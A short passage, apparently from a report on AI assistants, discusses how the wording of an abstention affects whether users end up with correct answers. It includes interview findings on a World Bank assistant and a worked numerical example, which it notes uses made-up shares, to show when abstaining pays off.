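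When the World Bank assistant abstains, it gives a reason and suggests how to reword the question. Of the people Karnatak and colleagues interviewed, one suggested that it also ask for the missing detail, such as a year or a government agency, and others wanted it to direct them to outside sources. One interviewee found a blunt "I don't know" rude.

These studies measured satisfaction and opinions. For high-stakes questions, it matters more whether users end up with the right answer, and the wording of the abstention could greatly affect that. Suppose that after a bare "I don't know", 40% of users ask a pharmacist, who is right 98% of the time, and the rest use a website that is right 80% of the time. Then 87% of users get the right answer. If a clear referral raises the share who ask a pharmacist to 80%, then 94% do. Ignoring delays, the assistant should abstain when its own chance of being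 right is below 87% with the bare reply, or below 94% with the referral, so the better wording justifies abstaining more often.

The shares in this example are made up, but an operator could estimate the real ones by following up with a sample of users after each kind of reply.
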